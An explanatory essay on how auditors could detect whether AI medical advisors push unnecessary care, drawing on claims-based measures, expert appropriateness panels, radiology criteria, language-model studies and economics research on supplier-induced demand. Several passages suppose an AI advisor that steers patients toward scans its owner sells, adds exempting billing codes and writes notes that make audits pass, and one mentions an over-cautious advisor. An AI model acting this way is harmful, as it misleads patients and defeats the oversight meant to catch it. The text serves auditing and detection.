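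### When the errors differ between groups

The measures' error rates already vary among human doctors. The older colonoscopy rule caught 19% of the unjustified procedures at VA facilities with low predicted overuse and 27% at those with high predicted overuse. Error rates also change over time. When US health care moved to a more detailed set of diagnosis codes in October 2015, the colonoscopy rule had to change too, and Adams and colleagues attribute most of its gain in sensitivity to the new codes. An audit that compared years before and after the switch would partly measure the change in codes.

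Coding habits can drift without such a switch. Flug and Lind (2017), in *Public reporting of MRI of the lumbar spine for low back pain*, examined 285,911 Medicare scans from 2009 to 2014, after Medicare had introduced a measure of back MRI at hospital outpatient departments. The share of scans with a diagnosis that would exempt them from the measure rose at hospitals. It rose about as much at clinics, which the measure did not cover, so the increase probably wasn't due to hospitals protecting their scores. Whatever the cause, the measure would have flagged fewer scans even if doctors had kept ordering the same ones.

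An AI advisor could cause a much faster change if it also drafted the notes and suggested the billing codes. Suppose it raises the share of unjustified orders from 10% to 12%, and also adds an exempting code to a quarter of the unjustified orders that the measure would otherwise have caught. Sensitivity in its group falls from 0.8 to 0.6. For 1,000 orders in each group, the counts would be:

| | No advisor | Advisor, same coding | Advisor, added codes |
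|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified orders | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Unjustified orders flagged | 80 | 96 | 72 |
| Justified orders flagged | 90 | 88 | 88 |
| All orders flagged | 170 | 184 | 160 |
| Flagged share | 17.0% | 18.4% | 16.0% |

The advisor has increased needless care by a fifth, but the measure shows an improvement. Even with 15 added codes instead of 24, the total would be 169, which is still below the figure for doctors without the advisor.

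The codes can all be accurate. Many people with back pain are tired, and a program that asks every patient about fatigue will record it more often than a busy doctor does. Under Schwartz's rule, that one code would exempt the scan. The antibiotic rule that Mafi and colleagues used has thousands of exempting codes, so there are even more ways to exempt a prescription.

More complete notes would also remove false alarms. If the advisor added codes to a quarter of the 88 wrongly flagged orders as well, the flagged share would drop to 13.8%. A tool that documented care accurately without influencing doctors' decisions would lower the share too. A fall in flags after doctors start using an advisor is therefore weak evidence that care has improved.

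### Sicker patients and a false accusation

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that an unbiased advisor is biased. Suppose 10% of orders are unjustified in both groups, but people who use the advisor are more likely to have symptoms that appear only in the notes. More of their justified orders will then look unjustified on the bill. If specificity is 0.85 in their group and 0.90 in the other, the flagged shares are 21.5% and 17.0%. The auditor would report a large increase in low-value care that did not happen.

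Sicker patients can cause a false accusation even when the measure is equally accurate in both groups, because specificity per order differs from specificity per patient. The specificities given so far are per order. Specificity per patient is the share of people without an unjustified order whom the measure does not flag. Most of these people had no order at all, so the measure could not have flagged them, which makes specificity per patient look high.

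The next table compares two groups of 1,000 patients with back pain. Each patient has at most one scan. Sensitivity is 0.8 and specificity per order is 0.9 in both groups.

| | Healthier group | Sicker group |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 100 | 200 |
| Unjustified scans | 20 | 20 |
| Unjustified scans flagged | 16 | 16 |
| Justified scans flagged | 8 | 18 |
| Specificity per patient | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Flags per 100 scans | 24 | 17 |
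| Flags per 1,000 patients | 24 | 34 |

Both groups had 20 needless scans. If the sicker group used the AI advisor, the advisor would appear to have raised low-value care by about 40% when counted per patient, but to have lowered it when counted per scan. A difference of only one percentage point in specificity per patient accounts for all ten extra flags.

Some published measures use services as the denominator, and others use people. The colonoscopy rule reports the share of screening colonoscopies that were low-value, which Chalmers, Brownlee and Saini call a "service-centric" approach in *How can routine colorectal cancer screening in the USA be considered low value ...?*. Schwartz's rules count per person. An auditor cannot use a specificity from a study of orders to correct a rate per patient. The specificity also depends on which orders the study included. The 97% for colonoscopies,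 for example, covers 2,171 procedures that were not for screening.

### What reading the notes can repair

Chart review can supply much of the information missing from bills if reviewers check unflagged services as well as flagged ones. The headache and neck artery studies checked only flagged services, which is enough to calculate a positive predictive value but not to count the unjustified services the rule missed.

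In the example of the advisor that adds codes, reviewing only flagged orders would not reveal the bias. Reviewers would confirm a similar share of flags in both groups, 45% in the advisor's (72 of 160) and 47% in the other (80 of 170). Among unflagged orders, however, 5.7% would be unjustified in the advisor's group (48 of 840), compared with 2.4% in the other (20 of 830). An auditor should therefore draw random samples of flagged and unflagged orders from both groups, hide each chart's group from the reviewers, and estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each group.

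This work is slow. The VA colonoscopy reviewers had to answer up to 78 questions about a patient. When two of them read the same 100 records, they disagreed about nine, usually over whether the colonoscopy had been for screening. Isaac and colleagues suggested in 2018 that software that can read free text might reduce this work. Language models now make that practical, and Kara and colleagues have had Claude and ChatGPT assess MRI requests. A model could read every note, which would help most with rare services, where a small sample contains few unjustified orders. But the model would also make errors, and doctors would have to check its error rates in each group. For instance, a model might be more likely to judge an order justified when the note is fluent and complete, as notes written by another AI system tend to be.

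Both methods also assume that the notes describe what happened. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, collected studies that checked medical records against direct observation, audio recordings or the accounts of standardised patients, people trained to present a set medical problem. In one comparison with standardised patients, records captured 65% of the unnecessary things doctors did. In a comparison with audio recordings, they captured 83% of blood pressure measurements but only 31% of the times a doctor advised a patient to stop smoking. Medical records capture conversations poorly, and conversation is how an AI advisor does most of its work.

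### An advisor that writes the record

Doctors have always had some influence over the evidence used to judge them. Isaac and colleagues suspected that the 92% rate for sinus infections was so high partly because doctors tended to enter the diagnosis only when they treated it. They also noticed that women under 65 often had a bone density scan because an earlier scan had found mild bone loss, and that the earlier scan often had no clear justification, so one low-value test had created the medical reason for the next. An AI advisor that recommended unnecessary scans in its first year could similarly have well-documented grounds for recommending more scans in its second.

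An advisor that writes the notes has much more influence, and reading the notes more carefully does not help. Suppose the woman with ten days of back pain tells the advisor that she is sleeping badly and feels worn out. The advisor writes "fatigue, pain at rest" and recommends an MRI. The billing code exempts the scan from the claims measure. A doctor reviewing the chart finds two items from a published list of red flags and approves the scan. A language model reading the same note would probably agree. All three checks depend on what the advisor chose to ask and how it phrased the answer, so their agreement is very little evidence that the scan was justified.

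The auditor needs evidence other than the advisor's own records. A full recording of the conversation would show whether the woman raised her tiredness herself or the advisor went looking for it. Notes that her doctor wrote before the advisor was introduced would show whether her history had changed. Standardised patients would provide the strongest evidence, because the auditor decides in advance whether they have any red flags and can compare the advisor's note with the script.

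## Expert panel ratings of appropriateness

An auditor who tests an AI advisor on invented patients still needs a standard for judging the advice. The best-known way to produce one is the RAND/UCLA method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed in the mid-1980s. A panel of doctors rates how appropriate one procedure is for each of hundreds of precisely described types of patient. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains how to run such a panel.

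### How a panel rates a procedure

Under this method, a procedure is appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost. Trials rarely cover the full range of patients doctors see, so the panel has to use its judgement to extend the evidence to the rest.

Researchers first review the literature so that every panellist works from the same evidence. They include weaker studies where no trials exist. The review takes at least six months of work if they start from scratch. Meanwhile, clinicians write a list of "indications", each describing one type of patient by symptoms, history and test results. For example, one indication for restoring blood flow to the heart describes a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries, a weakened heart, a very positive stress test and low to moderate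 surgical risk. No patient should fit two indications, and the procedure should be equally appropriate for all patients who fit the same one. Lists have ranged from about 200 indications for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery.

The panellists, often nine of them, then rate every indication twice on a scale from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They do the first round alone at home. For the second, they meet for a day or two, and each has a sheet showing their own first ratings and the spread of everyone else's. They discuss the indications on which they differ, sometimes splitting one in two when they find they had different patients in mind, and then rate again individually. The moderator does not push for consensus, because the meeting is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from fatigue and misunderstanding.

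The procedure is classed as appropriate for that indication if the panel's median (middle) rating is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the panel disagrees, the procedure is classed as uncertain whatever the median. Under the usual rule, a panel of nine disagrees when at least three members rate the indication 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

In 1995 a Swiss panel rated the appropriateness of back surgery for a severely disabled patient with a herniated disc, major muscle weakness and less than six weeks of sciatica, who had already had one course of non-surgical treatment. The first row of the table gives the panel's ratings, and the other rows are invented.

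| Nine ratings, in order | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 7, **7**, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Appropriate |
| 2, 2, 3, 6, **7**, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Uncertain (disagreement) |
| 3, 4, 5, 5, **5**, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 5 | Uncertain |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, **2**, 3, 3, 4, 6 | 2 | Inappropriate |

The rule for disagreement can decide the result by itself. Researchers in Madrid devised an alternative that works for a panel of any size. It takes the spread between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, and the panel disagrees if

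spread > 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from the middle of the spread to 5)

Fitch and colleagues apply this to twelve panellists, of whom eight gave ratings of 1 to 3 and four gave 7 or 8. The spread runs from 2.3 to 5.8, so its width is 3.5. Its midpoint is 4.05, which is 0.95 from 5 and gives a threshold of 3.78. Because the spread is narrower than the threshold, the panel does not disagree, and the median of 3 makes the procedure inappropriate. Under the older rule, a panel of twelve disagrees when at least four ratings fall at each end of the scale, so the same votes make the procedure uncertain. An auditor should therefore choose the rule before testing an advisor.

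Small clinical facts strongly affect these ratings. A European panel rated endoscopy, an examination of the gullet and stomach with a camera, for patients with atypical chest pain and no known heart disease. The panel rated it inappropriate if nobody had yet tested the heart. If heart tests were normal, the panel rated it appropriate when drugs for acid reflux had failed and uncertain when the patient had not tried them. An auditor can include such facts in a test case, or leave them out and see whether the advisor asks for them.

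### Would another panel agree?

In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) ran the method three times each for hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart by surgery or by widening an artery. For each procedure, they randomly drew three panels of nine from experts nominated by specialty societies, and all three panels rated the same scenarios.

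Any two heart panels agreed on 94% to 96% of scenarios about whether the procedure was inappropriate. For hysterectomy, agreement was between 70% and 88%. These figures flatter the method, because two panels that rarely call anything inappropriate will agree most of the time by chance. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

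A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Shekelle and colleagues found a kappa of 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels.

The heart figures allow a rough estimate of how often a second panel would agree when the first rates a scenario inappropriate. Agreement of 95% with a kappa of 0.52 implies chance agreement of about 90%, which two equally strict panels would reach if each rated about 5.5% of scenarios inappropriate. Out of 1,000 scenarios, each panel would rate 55 inappropriate, but only 30 would be on both panels' lists. The second panel would therefore agree with the first panel's inappropriate ratings only about 55% of the time. For hysterectomy the figure is about 69%, even though overall agreement was lower, because those panels rated far more scenarios inappropriate.

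Some of these conflicts were probably mild. The researchers counted "uncertain" as not inappropriate, so a median of 3 on one panel and 4 on another would count as a disagreement. But when they applied the criteria to real patients, one panel's criteria could classify twice the share of procedures as inappropriate as another's. Panels were much more consistent about when a heart procedure was necessary, with a kappa of 0.83.

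Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the criteria may be useful for comparing populations but should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients. Similarly, one recommendation that a panel rates inappropriate is weak evidence that an AI advisor is biased. A difference in the rate of such recommendations between two versions of the advisor is much better evidence if the same criteria apply to both, because any strictness in the panel's ratings then affects both versions equally.

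Ratings also depend on who sits on the panel. Fitch and colleagues report that single-specialty panels rate more indications as appropriate than mixed panels do. Within mixed panels, doctors who perform the procedure give the highest ratings and primary care doctors the lowest. The doctors who perform it may simply believe in it, but they are also paid for it, so criteria from a panel of surgeons would be a poor standard for judging an advisor whose owner sells surgery.

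### Phelps's objection

In 1993 the health economist Charles Phelps argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that when most care is appropriate, imperfect ratings overstate how much care is inappropriate. The same arithmetic applies to the older colonoscopy rule, which produced more false alarms than correct flags.

Rating errors may have inflated RAND's published rates of inappropriate care. *Appropriateness in Patient Care* lists a 1987 study of 1,677 coronary angiographies (X-ray examinations of the heart's arteries) that found 74% appropriate and 17% inappropriate. Suppose 90% of the unjustified examinations and 10% of the justified ones were rated inappropriate. The true rate of unjustified examinations would then be just under 9%, about half the published 17%.

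Panels can also miss inappropriate care. When Shekelle (2001) examined both kinds of error in *Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method to identify the overuse*, there was still no empirical evidence on the size of either, but the agreement between the heart panels limits how large the two errors could be. The next table shows two extreme explanations that each reproduce that agreement if the panels make their mistakes independently.

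| Per 1,000 scenarios | Panels only raise false alarms | Panels only miss cases |
|---|---|---|
| Truly inappropriate | 29 | 101 |
| Justified, but rated inappropriate | 26 | 0 |
| Inappropriate, but missed | 0 | 46 |
| Rated inappropriate by each panel | 55 | 55 |

In the first case, Phelps is right and the ratings give nearly twice the true figure, while in the second they understate it by almost half. Agreement between pairs of panels cannot show which case is closer to the truth, or reveal mistakes that all the panels share, perhaps because they read the same literature review.

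Evidence from patients is a more direct test of the ratings. Fitch and colleagues describe a panel that in 1984 rated surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery, when only one randomised trial of the operation existed. Over the next 14 years, six more trials confirmed the ratings for 44 indications and contradicted none. However, those indications covered only about 30% of the operations that surgeons performed. In another study, among patients who met a panel's criteria for a necessary heart procedure, those who had it were less likely to die than those who did not, after adjustment for other differences. This supports the panel's judgement about who needs the procedure, but it is weaker evidence about who should not have it, which an audit for excess care has to establish.

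Early RAND research also found that regions that performed more procedures did not have a higher share of inappropriate ones. The researchers took this as a sign that overuse and underuse exist side by side. A sceptic could answer that we would also expect a constant share if much of it were rating error. Either way, an AI advisor could greatly increase the number of procedures without changing the share that a panel would call inappropriate.

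Phelps's objection has most force against a single published rate, and less against a comparison in which the same errors affect both sides.

### The radiology criteria and the models tested on them

The ACR's criteria are among the largest sets that an auditor could use today. *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines* (Pambudi and Menolascina, 2025) describes a collection that began in 1993 and now covers 257 imaging and radiology topics, with more than 1,200 clinical variants. A variant is a narrower description of the patient, much like an indication in the RAND/UCLA method. More than 700 volunteer doctors maintain the collection, but in one survey only 2 of 126 doctors used it as their main resource when choosing a scan.

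That gap has led several teams to build language models that apply the criteria for the doctor. The results suggest that models do better when the answer is looked up than when they rely on their training. Yao, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence Is All You Need*, collected 1,599 one-line patient descriptions. They asked a model either to choose a scan directly or to name only the relevant ACR topic, after which an ordinary program looked up the scan. The second approach improved accuracy by at least 40%. Pambudi and Menolascina added a search system trained on the criteria, and their system named exactly the right set of procedures in 81% of test cases. Without the search system, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, did so in 14%.

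In a lookup of this kind, the recommendation comes from a published table, but the model still chooses the topic, and a biased model could choose the one that leads to a scan. The answer key can also favour scans. When several topics fitted a patient, the medical students who labelled the cases for Yao and colleagues used the more acute, life-threatening one. That rule is sensible in an emergency department, but it may give an over-cautious model a higher score than a balanced one.

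Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, trained a small model to reproduce the ACR's ratings. They took about 1,800 combinations of patient and procedure from 30 topics, and rewarded the model for reaching the ACR's rating by reasoning similar to the ACR's. A model that always answered "Usually Not Appropriate" would be right about 64% of the time, so the researchers used macro F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and gives the three rating categories equal weight. Always giving that answer would score about 26% on this measure, and their model scored 51.6%. A version trained to copy the correct ratings mostly answered "Usually Not Appropriate" and scored 36.7%.

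A model that has learned little more than to advise against scans can still achieve respectable accuracy. An auditor would see it recommend few scans on the ACR's topics, but that would be a poor guide to what it recommends when a patient's problem falls outside them.

The largest comparison used real CT referrals for 6,356 European patients. In *Comparison of CT referral justification using clinical decision support*, Saban, Alon and colleagues treated the recommendations of the ESR iGuide, a decision-support system from the European Society of Radiology, as correct. Independent experts matched its choice of test for 92.4% of referrals, GPT-4 for 88.8% and Claude-3 Haiku for 85.2%. Both models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. The models did worse on details, with GPT-4 agreeing with the system only 57.4% of the time on whether to use contrast dye.

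Specialists disagreed with the software in 7.6% of cases. Some of those disagreements may be the software's mistakes, so an auditor should not expect a good advisor to score 100%. The accuracy figures also don't show whether an advisor's errors lean toward more imaging or less. GPT-4 differed from the iGuide on roughly 700 referrals, and its accuracy would have been the same whether all of those differences meant more imaging or half meant more and half meant less. An audit for steering has to count errors toward more imaging separately from errors toward less.

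### When guidelines disagree

An auditor must also decide whose guideline is correct. In *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which a US society and a society elsewhere give conflicting advice about imaging the brain, head or spine. For a suspected acute stroke, for example, US protocols favour a quick CT scan, whereas French practice emphasises early MRI. They gave the cases to three models, from the US, France and China, without naming a guideline. Each model followed the US advice in 27 of the 30 cases, and asking in French made little difference.

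Even when the researchers named the non-US guideline and told the models to use it, the models applied it correctly in only 30% to 37% of cases. Attaching the guideline's full text raised this to between 80% and 90%.

A French auditor who scored these models against French guidelines could find a consistent preference for one type of scan and suspect a commercial motive, although the same preference in models from three countries points to their training data. Real commercial bias would be harder to spot if a company that sells MRI scans gave its advisor whichever guideline recommends them most often. The advisor would faithfully follow a respectable authority, and the bias would lie in the choice of guideline. An auditor could run the same cases on an advisor deployed by an owner with no financial interest in MRI, but would see the difference only if that owner had chosen its own guideline.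 The comparison should therefore include the documents each owner supplies as well as the model.

### Advice that breaks no rule

The criteria avoid several weaknesses of claims data. An auditor can score advice before anyone receives care, use clinical details that bills omit, and test the advisor on patients whom Medicare data leave out, such as the 40-year-old with back pain.

This approach is weakest in the uncertain middle category, which the ACR calls "May Be Appropriate". Penn Medicine, a hospital system in Philadelphia, uses the same label for services rated 4 to 6, including those whose balance of risk and benefit is equivocal. It also gives a service this label, with a score of 5, when most committee members' ratings lie away from the median. In these cases, either a doctor or an AI advisor can reasonably recommend the service or not.

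Suppose an auditor tests an advisor on 300 patients, 100 in each category, first with no financial interest and then with one. The results might look like this:

| Category | Patients | Scans advised, no interest | Scans advised, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Uncertain | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Inappropriate | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 300 | 150 | 200 |

The financial interest has increased the number of scans by a third, yet the advisor has not recommended a single inappropriate one. A reviewer who examined the 50 extra scans one at a time could defend them all. Only the comparison reveals the steering, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how many patients with uncertain cases should be scanned. An auditor should therefore include plenty of uncertain cases, which researchers who want clear answers tend to leave out. For example, Tziakouri and Menolascina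 excluded cases on which the ACR's experts had not reached consensus, and Pambudi and Menolascina scored their system only on procedures rated "Usually Appropriate".

An advisor also has some freedom in choosing among appropriate services. The RAND/UCLA method calls a procedure "necessary" only if it would be improper not to offer it and it has a reasonable chance of a benefit that is not small. Panels rate necessity in a separate third round. Fitch and colleagues note that for a diagnostic test such as endoscopy, most appropriate uses may not be necessary. An advisor could recommend all of these uses and still meet the appropriateness criteria. When the ACR rates several scans "Usually Appropriate" for the same patient, the advisor could always pick the one its owner sells.

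Panels also leave out cost, so they can rate a very expensive test appropriate because it does slightly more good than harm, even though many definitions would count it as low-value care. Fitch and colleagues say that panel ratings have agreed rather well with cost-effectiveness models, but an advisor with a financial interest would have reason to favour the services where the two disagree.

Another weakness is that the criteria are published, so a developer can train a model on all 257 topics, even without intending to cheat. The model may then handle imaging correctly while recommending too many blood tests, specialist referrals or follow-up appointments, which may earn a hospital group more than the scans would. An auditor could write new cases for these services, perhaps from Choosing Wisely recommendations, and keep the cases unpublished. For services without such recommendations, the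 auditor would have to convene a panel. A second panel would be worth the money if the verdict on a company depended on the first.

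## How economists detect supplier-induced demand

Claims measures and expert panels both require somebody to decide whether a service suited the patient. Economists who study supplier-induced demand have mostly tried to avoid that decision. They look for situations where patients' needs stay the same but the doctor's financial interest or the patient's knowledge changes, and check whether the care changes too. Such situations are hard to find, and the first test economists tried did not use one.

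### More doctors, more care

Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, trace the idea of induced demand to a 1974 paper by the economist Robert Evans. Early tests compared the amount of care across areas. If an area gains doctors, each doctor has fewer patients and earns less. Doctors who can create demand might make up the loss by recommending more care, so care per head should rise with the number of doctors per head. In 1978 Victor Fuchs found this pattern for surgery in the United States, and a later study by Cromwell and Mitchell found an effect about a third as large.

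However, doctors choose where to work. Gruber and Owings (1994), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, point out that an area whose residents favour surgery, or have generous insurance, will have more surgeons and more operations even if no surgeon misleads a patient. Zavras adds that where doctors are scarce, new ones may treat people who previously went without care.

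Fuchs, and Cromwell and Mitchell, tried to solve this problem by using only the variation in surgeon numbers explained by features of an area that attract doctors, such as its population and wages. Dranove and Wehner applied a similar method to childbirth, and their results implied that adding obstetricians to an area increased the number of births. Since obstetricians have little influence over how many babies people have, the results evidently reflected other differences between areas, and the surgery results probably did too.

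Comparing hospitals that use AI advisors with hospitals that do not would have the same weakness, because a hospital with growing demand may buy an advisor sooner. An auditor could borrow Dranove and Wehner's check by running the comparison on something the advisor cannot affect, such as the number of broken hips. If broken hips also appear to rise when a hospital adopts the advisor, the auditor should not trust the comparison's result for scans.

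### Shocks to doctors' income and fees

Gruber and Owings looked for a change in doctors' incomes that was unrelated to patients' needs. US births per head fell by 13.5% between 1970 and 1982, faster in some states than in others. Obstetricians earned about half their income from pregnancy and childbirth, so the fall could have cut their total income by nearly 7%. They could recover some of the loss by performing more caesareans, which paid about 40% more than vaginal births and often took less time.

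Gruber and Owings used records of more than 250,000 births to test whether caesarean rates rose most in the states where birth rates fell most. A 10% fall in the birth rate was associated with a rise of 0.97 percentage points in the caesarean rate. They estimated that pressure on obstetricians' incomes explained between 16% and 32% of the national shift towards caesareans. The rest of the shift had other causes, which may have included electronic monitoring of the baby and fear of lawsuits.

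The design works only if nothing else changed the need for caesareans in those states. Gruber and Owings could adjust for the mother's age and previous caesareans, but adjusting for complications was riskier. An obstetrician who performs a caesarean for the money still has to record a diagnosis that justifies it, so the incentive may partly determine the diagnoses. Obstetricians also tended to leave states where births were falling, which would have eased the financial pressure on those who stayed and made the measured effect smaller.

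Other studies use changes in fees. A fee cut gives doctors a reason to provide fewer services, because each one is less worthwhile, but also a reason to provide more, because their income falls. Gruber and Owings cite a study of a Medicare fee cut in Colorado, which found that doctors responded to a 10% cut by providing medical services that were 6.1% more intensive.

Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, found the opposite response. In 1997 Medicare merged the 210 regions it used for setting doctors' fees into 89. Fees rose in some places and fell in others because of where the new boundaries lay. On average, a 2% rise in fees led to 3% more care. The response was much larger for relatively elective procedures, such as cataract surgery, than for dialysis or cancer procedures.

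These studies show that fees affect treatment, but they are less convincing about inducement. If both fee cuts and fee increases can lead to more care, almost any result fits the theory. Higher fees may also have paid for care that patients wanted and had struggled to get. Clemens and Gottlieb checked whether patients with heart disease benefited from the extra care and found no significant effect on deaths, hospital stays or heart attacks. But their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

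Fee studies can also overstate the effect of fees when other trends coincide with fee changes. In *Physician Fees and Procedure Intensity*, Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1998) studied Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Medicaid paid a smaller premium for caesareans than private insurers, and they concluded that this explained between half and three-quarters of the gap in caesarean rates between Medicaid and private patients. Johnson and Rehavi put the 1998 estimate at 0.7 percentage points in the caesarean rate for each extra $100. A later replication, *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, used the same data and found that much of this relationship came from trends that coincided with the fee changes. It put the effect at about one percentage point per $1,000, several times smaller even after allowing for inflation.

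For an AI advisor, the equivalent of a fee change is a revenue deal. Suppose a chain of imaging centres agrees in March to pay the advisor's owner for each referral. An auditor could compare the advisor's advice in February and April. But the developer may also have updated the model in March for unrelated reasons, so the auditor should check whether advice about services outside the deal changed by as much. Clemens and Gottlieb's results suggest looking most closely at elective services, where doctors had the most room to respond to fee changes.

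An auditor of software has an advantage here because a company can alter an AI advisor overnight. Doctors took several years to respond fully to the new Medicare fees, and many other things change over several years. If the February version is still available, the auditor can give both versions the same cases on the same day, so a change in the patients can't explain any difference in the recommendations, though the unrelated update still could.

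### Patients who know as much as the doctor

Another way to look for induced demand is to compare patients who can judge a doctor's advice with patients who cannot. Johnson and Rehavi used doctors who were giving birth. They begin with a simple model in which an obstetrician gains from performing a caesarean but dislikes giving bad advice to a patient who will recognise it. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends a caesarean when the patient's need reaches

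threshold = clinically best threshold − π(1 − p) ÷ 2p

Here *π* is the extra profit from a caesarean, on the same scale as need, and *p* is the obstetrician's estimate of the chance that the patient can judge the advice. If *p* is 0.9, the threshold falls by only about 0.06π. If *p* is 0.2, it falls by 2π, so obstetricians advise many more women to have the operation. If there is no extra profit, the threshold stays at the clinically best level however little the patient knows. The model therefore predicts that patients' knowledge matters most where the financial incentive is large.

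To test this, Johnson and Rehavi linked a register of doctors to records of first births in California from 1996 to 2005. Their main sample covered 582,528 births in which at least one parent had a degree, and 3,286 of the mothers were doctors. About 15% of births took place in hospitals owned by a health insurer. The insurer bore the cost of each caesarean and paid nearly all its doctors a salary, so these hospitals had a reason to avoid the operation. At other hospitals, caesareans usually brought in more money than vaginal births.

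The next table gives caesarean rates after adjustment for the mothers' health, background and local area. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, from the rate for mothers at the other hospitals who were not doctors.

| | Other hospitals | Insurer-owned hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers who were not doctors | 0 | −4.6 |
| Mothers who were doctors | −1.9 | −1.7 |

The type of hospital made almost no difference to caesarean rates among mothers who were doctors, but a large difference among other mothers. At the other hospitals, the gap between doctors and non-doctors came entirely from caesareans performed after labour had begun. These women had already chosen to attempt a vaginal birth, so a preference for planned caesareans among non-doctors cannot explain the gap. In Texas, where the data included each doctor's specialty, mothers in specialties relevant to childbirth had caesarean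 rates about four points below those of non-doctors, while mothers in other specialties had rates only about one point below. If obstetricians were just being more careful with colleagues, specialty should not have mattered so much.

Insurer-owned hospitals may not be a neutral benchmark. If the doctors' choices in the table are a better guide, those hospitals performed about 2.9 points too few caesareans, and the other hospitals performed only about 1.9 points too many. Johnson and Rehavi did find that non-doctors at the insurer-owned hospitals had more serious tears and more heavy bleeding than non-doctors elsewhere. The estimate of 2.9 is rough, because only 520 doctors gave birth at those hospitals, and families who chose that insurer may have differed in unrecorded ways. An auditor who treated the insurer-owned hospitals as neutral would put the other hospitals' excess at 4.6 points.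 Similarly, an auditor who compares a hospital's AI advisor with an insurer's is comparing two financial interests, and the difference will not show how far either is from good advice.

*Comparison of health care utilization among patients affiliated and not affiliated* (Si, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to a national survey in China. It compared people who worked in health care, or had a relative who did, with similar people without such a link. The two groups were about equally likely to have had a recent outpatient visit (3.7% and 4.3%), but those without a link paid an average of 1,126 yuan per visit, compared with 446 yuan for those with one.

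This is weaker evidence than the caesarean study. The cost comparison includes only 32 patients with a link to health care, and the researchers matched people on their general health but not on the illness that led to the visit. Hospitals may also charge their own staff and families less. Doctors do not always use less care than other people. Si and colleagues describe a 1974 study in which American doctors reported at least as much surgery as lawyers, businessmen and ministers, perhaps because surgery was easier for them to arrange. By contrast, a Swiss survey of seven major operations found that doctors had about a third fewer of them than the general population.

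With an AI advisor, the auditor can keep the patient the same and change only what she appears to know. The woman with ten days of back pain could mention in one version that she is a radiologist, and in another that she has never heard of an MRI. A difference in the advice could come from steering or from excessive caution, since an over-cautious advisor might also be quicker to send a novice for a scan in case she misses a warning sign. The auditor should therefore check whether the gap between expert and novice grows when the advisor's owner earns money from the scan, as Johnson and Rehavi's model predicts for a doctor who induces demand.

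### Undercover patients

Researchers can struggle to tell legitimate treatments from unnecessary ones after the fact, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Some economists have avoided this problem by sending in patients whose condition they already know.

For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one man to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. He had slight decay in the enamel between two teeth, which Swiss guidelines say a dentist should not fill. Four dentists who advised the researchers examined him and agreed that he needed no filling. He took the same X-ray to every visit and asked for a diagnosis, a recommendation and a cost estimate.

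Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. Each of them proposed between one and six fillings, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, and together they identified at least 13 different teeth to fill. The advisers re-examined his teeth during the study and confirmed that his condition had not changed.

To help explain the 28% rate, Gottschalk and colleagues looked at how busy each dentist was. Dentists who recommended a filling could offer an appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others, which is consistent with some of them trying to fill empty hours. The number of other dentists nearby had no significant effect. Waiting times varied widely both in areas with many dentists and in areas with few, so the number of dentists was a poor guide to how much any one of them needed work. This is another reason to doubt the early studies of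 doctors per head.

However, the researchers did not choose which dentists were busy. Less skilled dentists might attract fewer patients and also misread more X-rays, and Gottschalk and colleagues accept that diagnostic errors may explain part of the result. Errors are unlikely to explain all of it, because the recommendations also depended on what the patient wore. When he did not mention a second opinion, 38% of dentists recommended a filling if he wore cheap clothes, and 20% if he wore a good suit and an expensive watch. The researchers had no firm explanation for why the rate was higher when he wore cheap clothes. When he said he had also sent the X-ray to an online service for advice, the rate was 27% in either outfit.

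Undercover studies of prescribing in China came closer to isolating the financial motive, because hospital doctors there could receive kickbacks on drugs patients bought from the hospital pharmacy. In *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, Currie, Zhang and Lin sent pairs of trained patients with identical flu-like complaints to the same doctor. One patient in each pair asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate. The question cut the share of patients who received an antibiotic from 64% to 39%, according to Gottschalk and colleagues.

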